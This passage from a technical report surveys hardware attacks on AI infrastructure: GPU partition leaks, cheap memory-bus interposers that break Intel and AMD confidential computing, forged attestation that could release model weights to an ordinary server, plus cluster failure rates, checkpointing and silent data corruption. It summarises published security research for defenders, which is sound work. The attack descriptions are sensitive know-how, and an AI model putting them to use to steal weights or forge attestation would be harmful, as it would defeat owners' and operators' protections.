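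The report lists many places from which an attacker could make such changes, including firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. The easiest is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute. That presumably excludes breaking into the host or its firmware, which is usually the hard part.

Breaking into baseboard management controllers is realistic. NVIDIA's security researchers examined the controllers' firmware, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

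An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. Eclypsium says that the problem is not specific to NVIDIA, and 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. Both companies gain from the publicity. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring products, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups. NVIDIA announced a new security platform along with its reply. These interests are a reason to discount claims about how likely the attack is, but not the basic result, since software that can write to a model's memory can change the model.

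Confidential computing should stop the host from doing this, unless the attacker has also broken into the confidential virtual machine or the GPU's firmware. The regular fingerprint checks that Banerjee and Aarne propose would detect the change only if they covered the copy in the GPU's memory and ran on software the attacker does not control.

### How much a failed attack proves

One working attack refutes a general claim of isolation. PAGE404 works on one product and leaks little information, but it shows that MIG partitions on a GH200 are not fully isolated from each other. This does not mean that every cluster is exposed. A company that is the only user of its cluster has no hostile customers there, but a malicious software package or an AI model that runs its own experiments could have the same access as a hostile customer.

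Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones, as the history of Rowhammer shows. In 2025, GPUHammer reported eight bit flips on the A6000, all of which ECC would have corrected. An operator could reasonably have concluded that ECC solved the problem, but a year later a better attack defeated ECC on the same card.

HBM may well be harder to attack from a GPU program, but the failed attempts so far are not strong evidence that it is safe. The GPUHammer team found no bit flips in the HBM of an A100, but they tried only certain access patterns. They note that the memory's built-in error correction could have hidden single flips. Other researchers, using special test equipment, had already flipped bits in an older generation of HBM by opening a row about 20,000 times.

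## What attack experiments with physical access show

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in plug-in memory modules outside the CPU. The CPU encrypts everything it sends to them, so someone who taps the wires should see only scrambled data. Five experiments between 2024 and 2026 defeated this protection on Intel and AMD server CPUs, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. None of the experiments read a GPU's own memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode usually relies on one of these CPUs.

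Four of the five experiments used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attackers also controlled the host's software, as a hostile operator does in the threat model for confidential computing.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel (2022) describes its encryption method, AES-XTS, as taking the data's physical address into account. AMD's method works in much the same way. For a 16-byte block of data P, the encrypted block C is:

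C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ (xor) gives a 1 wherever two bit strings differ. For a given key, T depends only on the address.

In a four-bit example, suppose T is 0011 at some address and the CPU stores P = 0101 there. P ⊕ T is 0110. If the cipher E turns 0110 into 1000, the memory receives 1000 ⊕ 0011, or 1011. T is different at another address, so the same data gives a different result there, and an attacker who moves encrypted data to that address gets garbage. But the memory receives 1011 every time the CPU writes 0101 to the first address, so someone watching the wires can see that a value has returned. If they can work out what the value was the first time, they can add 1011 and its plaintext to a dictionary for that address.

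A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of model weights holds eight 16-bit numbers, which have far too many combinations to list, so this method would not reveal the weights directly. Signing keys are more exposed because signing software works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using one of a few known values at each step, and an attacker can tell from the ciphertexts which value it used.

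WireTap, published in October 2025, used this weakness against SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines. The researchers said they extracted an attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). Their target was a server with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the interposers used in WireTap and a related attack cost $50 to $1,000, with WireTap's at the upper end.

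The same group extended the attack to DDR5, the current generation, and called it TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report building their setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. It could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, but because they controlled the operating system, they could steer the data they wanted onto that channel. From a single signing operation, they recovered an Intel key used in attestation for both SGX and TDX, which let them sign reports for machines with no protection.

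The team also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors and extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because earlier attackers had learned secrets by observing that memory from software. The feature does not hide the encrypted data from someone monitoring the wires.

### Old data can pass as current

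The formula also includes no record of when the CPU wrote the data, so the encryption does not guarantee that the CPU reads back the latest value, a property called freshness. Suppose a program changes "access allowed" to "access denied", and an attacker stops the second value from reaching memory. The CPU later reads the old ciphertext, decrypts it correctly and finds "access allowed".

In the BadRAM attack, from December 2024, researchers altered the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the CPU. The chip then reported too large a size, which gave some memory locations two addresses and let the host overwrite protected data through the second one. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that equipment costing under $10 let them fake attestation reports and put backdoors in any virtual machine protected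 by AMD's SEV. According to Tyson's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico*, Intel's SGX and Arm's equivalent already had countermeasures.

AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware that looks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. In 2025 members of the BadRAM team built Battering RAM, an interposer that behaves normally during that check and creates the duplicates afterwards. KU Leuven, where several of them work, says the device cost less than 50 euros. It gave them read and write access to SGX memory on Intel servers, and SecurityWeek reports that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP. The device worked only with DDR4, because DDR5 sends its commands differently.

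Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) introduced one that runs at full speed and makes the memory discard chosen writes without the CPU detecting it. The paper lists $159 of parts per device, not counting research or assembly.

On TDX, discarding selected memory writes gave an attacker's virtual machine access to any memory address. In the default mode, which Intel (2026) calls logical integrity, the researchers switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

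TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode makes it harder to tamper with another machine's data. Even with this mode on, an attacker could start a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replace its recorded fingerprint with that of a trusted virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that no earlier interposer attack had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

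| Attack | Memory and processors | Equipment | Main result | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5; AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | Under $10 | Faked attestation and backdoors | AMD rated it medium severity and issued new firmware |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4; Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP broken | Out of scope, no fix from AMD |
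| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4; Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5; Intel Xeon, 4th generation to Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, no fix from AMD |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5; Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Readable memory and forged attestation on TDX | Coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

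### Counters, authentication codes and a tree

In a remedy engineers have known for years, the CPU keeps a counter for each 64-byte line of memory, increments it at every write and uses it to calculate T. Writing the same data twice then produces two different ciphertexts, so a dictionary is useless. The CPU also stores an authentication code for each line, which works like the tags on NVIDIA's encrypted messages but covers the address and counter too.

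There are too many counters to keep on the chip, so the CPU stores them in the same untrusted memory. An attacker could therefore put back an old line along with its old code and old counter, and everything would match. To catch this, the CPU builds a hash tree. It groups the counters in eights and authenticates each group using another counter one level up. It then groups those counters in the same way, and continues until a single group remains, which it keeps on the chip. Old data now fails the check because the attacker cannot change the counters on the chip to match it.

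A tebibyte of memory has 2⁴⁰ bytes. At 2⁶ bytes per line, that is 2³⁴ lines, or about 17 billion. Each level of the tree divides this number by eight (2³). Eleven levels cover only 2³³ lines, half the total, so the tree needs 12. With the top level on the chip, reading one line requires fetching up to 11 pieces of the tree first, and a write has to update every level. The CPU can avoid much of this work by caching recently used parts of the tree.

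The tree also takes up space. If each group fills one 64-byte line and each authentication code takes 8 bytes, the tree needs about 146 GiB and the codes 128 GiB, together more than a quarter of the memory.

Intel's SGX for PCs protected against these attacks, but it supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up the protection to reach 1 TB on servers. The size of the integrity tree was probably a bigger obstacle than its number of levels. Making the memory 2,048 times larger than 512 MiB adds only four levels to the original eight, but the tree grows from about 73 MiB to 146 GiB, so a much smaller share of it fits in the cache and far more checks require reading from memory.

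An integrity tree would also reduce availability somewhat. When a check fails, the CPU can't distinguish an attack from a memory fault that ECC missed, and the safe response to either is to stop.

Intel has told the TEE.fail team that new microcode cannot change the encryption hardware, so existing processors cannot get this protection through an update. One compromise for future chips would be to build a tree only for a small region of memory that holds keys, page tables and attestation software. That would probably have stopped the thefts of Intel's attestation keys, but customers' keys in ordinary memory would still be exposed.

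*YAVIN* (2026), a design for edge devices, puts a TEE in the memory as well as in the processor. The two TEEs share secret state and authenticate what they send each other over the untrusted wires. In principle, the processor could then detect a missing write without a tree, but users would have to trust the memory's manufacturer. The servers in these experiments use ordinary memory modules.

### How a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU's protection

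Before releasing the key to a model's weights, the owner's software normally checks signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, and the CPU's report is needed to tie that GPU to a particular virtual machine.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can run an ordinary server and sign a report describing it as an approved confidential machine. The attacker can get the second report, which covers the GPU, from a real GPU in another computer without breaking that GPU's security. Because both signatures are valid, the owner of the weights releases the decryption key, and the ordinary server decrypts the weights in memory that its administrator can read.

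Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They used a stolen key and presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, then passed the NVIDIA check while running without protection.

Some systems try to prevent such a swap by putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's signed report, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do in PAL\*M. This works only while the CPU's key is secret, because anyone who steals the key can forge a CPU report that contains any GPU's report. PAL\*M's threat model excludes attacks on the memory wires, so its formal proof does not cover this case.

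An attacker with one stolen attestation key can pass off any number of fake machines as genuine until someone revokes the key. To catch this, an owner could watch for a single chip that appears to be running in too many places at once.

DDRop could let an attacker control a real GPU in confidential mode without a stolen key, by using a virtual machine with a backdoor and a forged fingerprint. The GPU would still encrypt its traffic and protect its memory as designed, but it would do so for the attacker. Huawei's Ascend-CC would avoid this weakness because its design treats everything on the host as untrusted.

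### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but both consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) took the same position on Battering RAM a month earlier.

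The case for excluding physical attackers is that server TEEs are meant for data centres, where guards, locked cages and cameras already control who can touch a machine. An attacker who can't reach the motherboard can't install an interposer. Using a full hash tree to protect against physical attackers would also slow down memory for every customer, including the many who worry only about software attacks.

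The researchers object that confidential computing is supposed to keep data secret even from the cloud provider, which employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that physical access to a server could come through technicians or contractors, tampering during delivery, or compulsion by law enforcement. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely in software.

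AMD's record shows that where vendors draw the line on physical attacks is partly a practical matter. AMD fixed BadRAM (*Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*), but it had a principled reason to, because on some modules an attacker could carry it out without touching the server. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) is stronger evidence, because it covers a different attack that does need physical access. AMD placed that attack outside its threat model and still issued firmware fixes. Vendors seem willing to go beyond their stated scope when firmware can solve the problem.

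Vendors are entitled to define what their products withstand, and they published these limits before the attacks. Their claim that "the operator cannot read your data" covers the operator's software and remote administrators, but not a technician with physical access to the hardware. Excluding physical attacks disqualifies these products for SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues list the exclusion among the gaps in commercial accelerators.

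### Proving who manages a machine

Until new hardware arrives, customers can check who manages the machine as well as what it runs. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its CPUs. The customer's software compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. Evidence signed with a key stolen from a server elsewhere fails the comparison, because Intel's or AMD's certificates tie the key to the chip it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

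Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, designed TEE Anchor to cover Intel, AMD and Arm. The Arm tests used an emulator because no hardware was available.

These certificates make security depend again on the organisation's guards and purchasing staff. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines or tamper with them before delivery. A chip might also pass if someone copied its key before the organisation bought it, so Sakurai suggests resetting such information when a server goes into use.

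### A large cloud, a rented server and strangers' machines

The vendors' case is strongest for a hyperscale cloud. To read one customer's memory, an attacker has to find the right server among many thousands, reach it unnoticed and control its host software. A provider can divide these abilities among different people. This protects against a rogue technician, but much less against a provider that decides, or is ordered, to read the memory.

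Forging attestation is easier because the attacker does not need to enter the cloud and can get the key from a genuine server bought second-hand. The attacker must then get the customer to connect to a fake machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that the protocol combining attestation with an encrypted connection allows this. An attacker could redirect a client to a compromised machine after the client had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

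Guards also don't help if an attacker can extract a key with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's 3rd-generation EPYC processors that recovers the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. If the chip belonged to a certified server, a forged report would carry the right identifier and also pass Sakurai's check.

When a customer rents a server from a small hosting company, the people who run the host software may also have physical access to the racks. A contract with a known company deters some misconduct, but the customer has little technical protection against it. A model owner is in a worse position when a customer runs the weights on the customer's own premises, as OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest allows, because the party the owner wants to exclude controls the cage and the guards. A tamper-responding enclosure around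 the whole server would address this, if one were available at that size.

Decentralised networks go further and run TEEs on strangers' machines. One is Targon, which rents out GPUs belonging to providers who stay anonymous. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how it tries to keep them honest:

- Each provider receives an encrypted virtual machine, and Targon releases the disk key only after Intel's attestation service has checked the machine.
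- Targon ties the virtual machine to the provider's internet address, which makes it harder to copy the machine elsewhere.
- The machine attests again about every 72 minutes, with a new random number each time and the GPU's report inside the CPU's.

These measures make it harder to copy a virtual machine or reuse an old report. They would not stop a provider who has extracted the key from its own CPU, because the provider could sign a new report containing the right random number and send it from the right address. Targon's hardware list includes 5th-generation Xeons, which Intel says TEE.fail affects. Targon's GPUs run in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted on Hopper servers. A provider could also try to tap those links, though that would probably be much harder than tapping a memory module.

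The vendors' argument does not support such a network, because any guards work for the provider. Two of the six people who wrote the Targon paper work at Intel. The paper describes a system in which the potential attacker owns the building, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's position that physical attacks are out of scope.

TEE.fail shows that an attack on one machine in a blockchain network can harm the network's other users. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key of one node of Secret, a network for confidential contracts whose validators all share one master key. They used the node's key to obtain the master key, which exposed the contracts of the whole network. On BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, they showed that an operator could see other people's trades and profit by acting first, undetected.

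After learning of the attack, several of these projects began to require proof that a machine is in a known cloud, or to admit only CPUs on an approved list. These rules exclude unknown operators who have an interposer, along with most who don't.

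## What fleet records show about failures and wrong results

Companies that run AI clusters record why their machines stop. The published records list hardware faults, software bugs and maintenance as the causes of lost time, and none lists an attack. A fault can also make a chip return wrong results without stopping, and these errors are much harder to count.

### How often training stops

The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a failure every 2.78 hours for the same run. That rate would give 466 failures in 54 days, so the figure probably includes planned stops.

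One failure stops the whole run because no GPU can start the next training step until all of them have exchanged their gradients.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, the rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, so the newer rate is roughly 40% lower. But the newer job used twice as many GPUs, so it still stopped about every two and a half hours.

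| Cause of interruption (Meta, 32,000 GPUs) | Share |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe connection | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU processors | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's kernel | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
| Invalid numbers or silent data corruption | 5.5% |
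| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU processors used to be the largest cause on this list. Meta fixed some failure modes and started removing faulty GPUs more quickly, which left memory as the largest cause. Some of the drive failures came from a firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data.

The figures from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are quite different. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. Errors reported by NVIDIA's CUDA software made up 36%, and GPU memory errors only 0.3%. Another 26% came from overloaded CPUs, full CPU memory or full disks, and 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Most of these jobs must have been small, and a small job is more likely to stop because of a mistake in its code than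 a broken chip.

The same symptom can also have several causes. In ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced 62 illegal memory accesses in one month. They blamed user code for 41 and the infrastructure for 21.

Operators have published less about the newest systems, in which more GPUs depend on shared parts. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through 18 switch chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). No operator appears to have published a failure rate for such racks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest, attributing most NVLink faults to failed switches. It also mentions memory errors, and network card failures that made jobs hang instead of crash. Software resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures automatically, but that figure doesn't measure how often failures happened.

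Operators also choose which runs and months to publish, which can make a cluster look more reliable than it was. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, is unusual in reporting a poor first month, when only 86.3% of the accelerators were available, compared with 98.3% in the last month.

### Why more chips mean more stops

If a job needs N parts, and each part fails independently once every m hours on average, the job stops once every m ÷ N hours on average.

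The Llama 3 run had one interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU time, so the owner of a single GPU might never see one. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs stops every three hours, and one on 100,000 would stop every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operator's account of a 504-GPU cluster, cites the same half-hour estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. This is hard to reconcile with their own data, because 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day would give one about every 50 minutes. A larger cluster may have additional problems, such as longer links between buildings, but the researchers do not explain the difference. They also call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another.

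The expected time between network link failures depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. Alibaba measured a failure rate of 0.057% of links per month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 13 hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that 100,000 links with an average life of five years would produce a first failure in under half an hour.

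Some parts slow down instead of failing. This can be worse for the operator, because the rest of the cluster waits for the slow part and no error message identifies it. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work a run has to repeat after a failure, but if training pauses for each save, it also increases the total time spent paused.

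Let τ be the time between saves, d the length of each pause and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction d ÷ τ of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves, so it wastes τ ÷ 2 of work, which is a fraction τ ÷ 2M of the time. As long as d is much shorter than M, the total is roughly:

loss = d ÷ τ + τ ÷ 2M

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal. This gives the best interval and the loss at that interval:

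τ = √(2dM)

loss = √(2d ÷ M)

If a run fails every three hours and each save pauses it for one minute, the operator should save every √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10.5% of its time. If each save takes a tenth as long, six seconds, the operator should save every six minutes, and the loss falls to about a third of that, 3.3%.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the pause length, d, to the mean time between failures, M. If Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes in a 100,000-GPU cluster is right, six-second pauses would cause a 10.5% loss, the same as one-minute pauses cause in a cluster that fails every three hours.

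ByteDance has almost eliminated the pause in training to save a checkpoint. Each server copies its part of the checkpoint into its own CPU memory and sends a second copy to another server when the network would otherwise be idle. Wan and colleagues report that saving at every step this way takes less than 0.9% of training time. The second server is outside the groups that the first one works with, because ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group at once and would otherwise lose both copies.

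Fast checkpoints can conflict with confidentiality because they put extra copies of the weights in host memory. A confidential virtual machine would protect these copies but slow the copying. Yin and Wang found that copying to the GPU slowed about fivefold. If copying from the GPU slows as much and training has to wait for it, the loss from checkpoints rises by a factor of √5, from 3.3% to about 7%.

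### Restarting less of the cluster

The formula leaves out restart time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting takes up to 10 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Just setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. If the cluster fails every 18 minutes and spends 10 of those minutes recovering, it trains for 44% of the time.

Their solution divides the cluster into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others continue training. The restarted replica then copies the current weights from a healthy one. It contributes zeros to the next exchange of gradients, after which all replicas have the same weights again. This cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3, and they estimate that it raises the share of useful time from 44% to 80%.

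The benefit depends heavily on the 18-minute figure. With a failure every 50 minutes, the old method would already reach 80% and the new one about 94%. The researchers found no significant loss of model quality, but they tested this with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there.

Google uses a similar method for its TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when a group of chips fails, training resumes without it after tens of seconds, instead of 10 minutes or more. Throughput stays at about 97% while the group recovers.

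Google reports goodput, the share of a system's normal training speed that turns into useful progress. *Gemini* (2023) reports that keeping spare copies of the model in memory raised goodput from 85% to 97% on its largest job. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several much larger groups of chips in different data centres. ByteDance reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Companies define these measures differently, so small differences between their figures mean little.

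Hardware failures are easier to handle when serving a finished model than when training one. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system in which the operator moves the affected part of the service to healthy machines, while a failure in training requires the whole job to restart.

### Spare parts and routes around faults

Spare circuits can prevent some restarts. Memory chips contain spare rows of cells, and when a row becomes unreliable, the memory can redirect its addresses to a spare. Google's newest training chip, Ironwood, applies the same idea to arithmetic by including a spare row in the unit that multiplies matrices.

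Operators also keep whole machines in reserve. ByteDance checks its spare servers and installs their software in advance, then leaves them in a low-power mode. It aims to have enough spares 99% of the time. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 1,200 servers would average 2.8 interruptions a day. If each interruption took one server out of service, seven spares would be enough on 99% of days.

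Google links its chips in a grid, where a failed chip would normally leave a gap. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google avoids this by building the grid from cubes of 64 chips and connecting the cubes through optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. When a chip or its host fails, the switches disconnect the whole cube and connect a spare cube in its place within milliseconds.

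A full Ironwood system has 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes. It can run four 32-cube jobs with 16 cubes to spare. Without spares, the hosts would have to be extremely reliable. A 32-cube job needs 512 hosts, and if each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only 60% of the time.

Ordinary networks can have alternative routes too. Alibaba connects each server to two independent switches, so losing one does not cut the server off. In an NVL72 rack, each GPU has a link to each of the 18 switch chips. If one chip failed and the software could use the other 17, the GPUs would keep about 94% of their bandwidth.

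*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed the vendor's help. Meta's hardware-related interruptions come to a similar rate, about 5% of servers a month, although a reboot fixed some of them. Such rates are a problem for the sealed enclosures that Petrie and Aarne propose. An NVL72 rack has 18 trays of processors, so at a failure rate of 2% per tray a month, it would lose one about every three months. Many failures would need only a reset, but a rack that nobody may open would still need far more spares than an annual failure rate of 5% implies.

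### Health monitoring

NVIDIA's driver gives many GPU faults a numbered code, and operators use these codes to decide which machines to remove. ByteDance's software also checks network cards, temperatures and other signs every few seconds.

When a job hangs without an error, the operator must find which GPU the others are waiting for. Meta's software collects records from every GPU and traces back from the waiting GPUs to the ones that stopped. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

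Operators often don't need an exact diagnosis before restarting a job. If one group of servers behaves differently from the rest, ByteDance removes the whole group, restarts the job on spares and looks for the faulty machine later. In one case it removed six servers, and several days of tests found defective GPU cores in two of them. Leaving four healthy servers unused for a few days wastes far less computing time than keeping thousands of GPUs idle during the tests.

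### Smoothing the power supply

Synchronised training also strains the power supply. Accelerators draw more power while computing than while waiting for gradients, and they all switch between the two at nearly the same moment. If 100,000 accelerators each draw 1,000 watts while computing and 500 while waiting, the site's demand falls and rises by 50 megawatts at every training step. Swings of this size can disturb generators and the local grid, and may trip equipment that protects the supply.

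Capacitors or batteries can absorb the swings in power demand by charging while the accelerators wait and discharging when they start again. For a one-second wait in this example, each accelerator needs 500 joules of storage, enough to run it for half a second, and the whole site needs about 14 kilowatt-hours. The storage needs little capacity, but it has to respond quickly and survive a great many cycles. Without storage, an operator can keep demand steady by having the accelerators do useless calculations while they wait, but this wastes electricity.

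### How a defective chip gets a sum wrong

An arithmetic circuit has a fixed time, less than a billionth of a second, to produce each result. If a wire or transistor has become slightly too slow, one bit may not have settled when the next part of the chip reads it. The chip then continues with the wrong bit. Nothing triggers an error report, because the circuit did complete an operation.

Jouppi and colleagues attribute these defects to ageing and to faulty chips that passed factory tests. Voltage, temperature and particular patterns of data can trigger an error. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, but 40% appeared about a year into service. The vendor suspects that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

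When the team reran the workload that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts. One GPU made mistakes only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal.

Wrong results from hardware can look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU made an error while sorting data for different parts of a model. The program crashed later, in correct code, with a message about mismatched sizes. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

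### What wrong results do to a model

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Amazon and Harvard. They took 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that two healthy servers gave exactly the same results. Any difference therefore had to come from the faulty hardware.

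The researchers first compared the output of each part of the model and replaced wrong values with correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 faulty servers produced wrong values. On eight of these, fewer than one value in 100,000 was wrong, but on the worst server, 2.9% were wrong for one type of calculation. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large.

The effect on the gradients was smaller. In the worst step on the worst server, the error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

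When the errors were allowed to accumulate during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) was almost identical on the faulty and healthy servers. But the weights drifted apart, and at a similar speed on most servers, whether errors were common or rare. One server matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps and then drifted just as quickly. This suggests that even a tiny error can create small differences in the weights that then grow without further errors.

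When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, even though training had taken a different path. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy server changed the answers at least as much.

The exception was one server where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning. The resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy server's model scored 90.8%. On two other servers, the loss jumped earlier and training had time to recover.

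The experiment used fairly small models on single servers. In a large cluster, a faulty server supplies only a small part of each combined gradient, which dilutes an ordinary error. But combining the gradients also passes the error to every copy of the model, and averaging does little to dilute an extremely large error. Meta found 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped above 10 million.

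Researchers can study far more situations by simulating faults than with 15 real servers, but they have to decide what the faults look like. *TrainSDC* (2026) simulated faults and found that some large errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting damage.

### How common wrong results are

Google expected silent data corruption to affect its first Gemini training run every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption, or 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions. In Meta's newer 32,000-GPU job, invalid numbers or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days.

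These counts include only errors that somebody noticed. ByteDance has since checked calculations during model training, and *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure (a crash or invalid numbers), so an operator that waited for one would have missed the other 15. If the same proportion applied to Llama 3, its six recorded cases would imply about 36 in total, but Meta used different hardware and detection methods.

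Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. The errors always recurred on the same devices. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but the fault came back a month later, so it is risky to reboot a suspect machine and return it to service.

Even 18 is a minimum, because the system did not check every operation. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU that had made its error in an unprotected part of the model, and there is no way to count the errors that all the methods missed.

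ByteDance's two studies also reach different conclusions about memory. Zheng and colleagues rule it out as a source of the errors they saw because ECC protects it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose HBM flipped a single bit without triggering ECC. ECC should repair such a flip, so they suspect that it failed.

### Screening and replay

Screening means running a calculation with a known answer on each machine. Meta (2025) runs one set of tests during maintenance, and these take 45 to 60 days to cover every machine. Another set runs for milliseconds or seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. Ironwood has a tester built into its matrix unit. Google uses this tester in the factory, again before a chip goes into service, and during operation.

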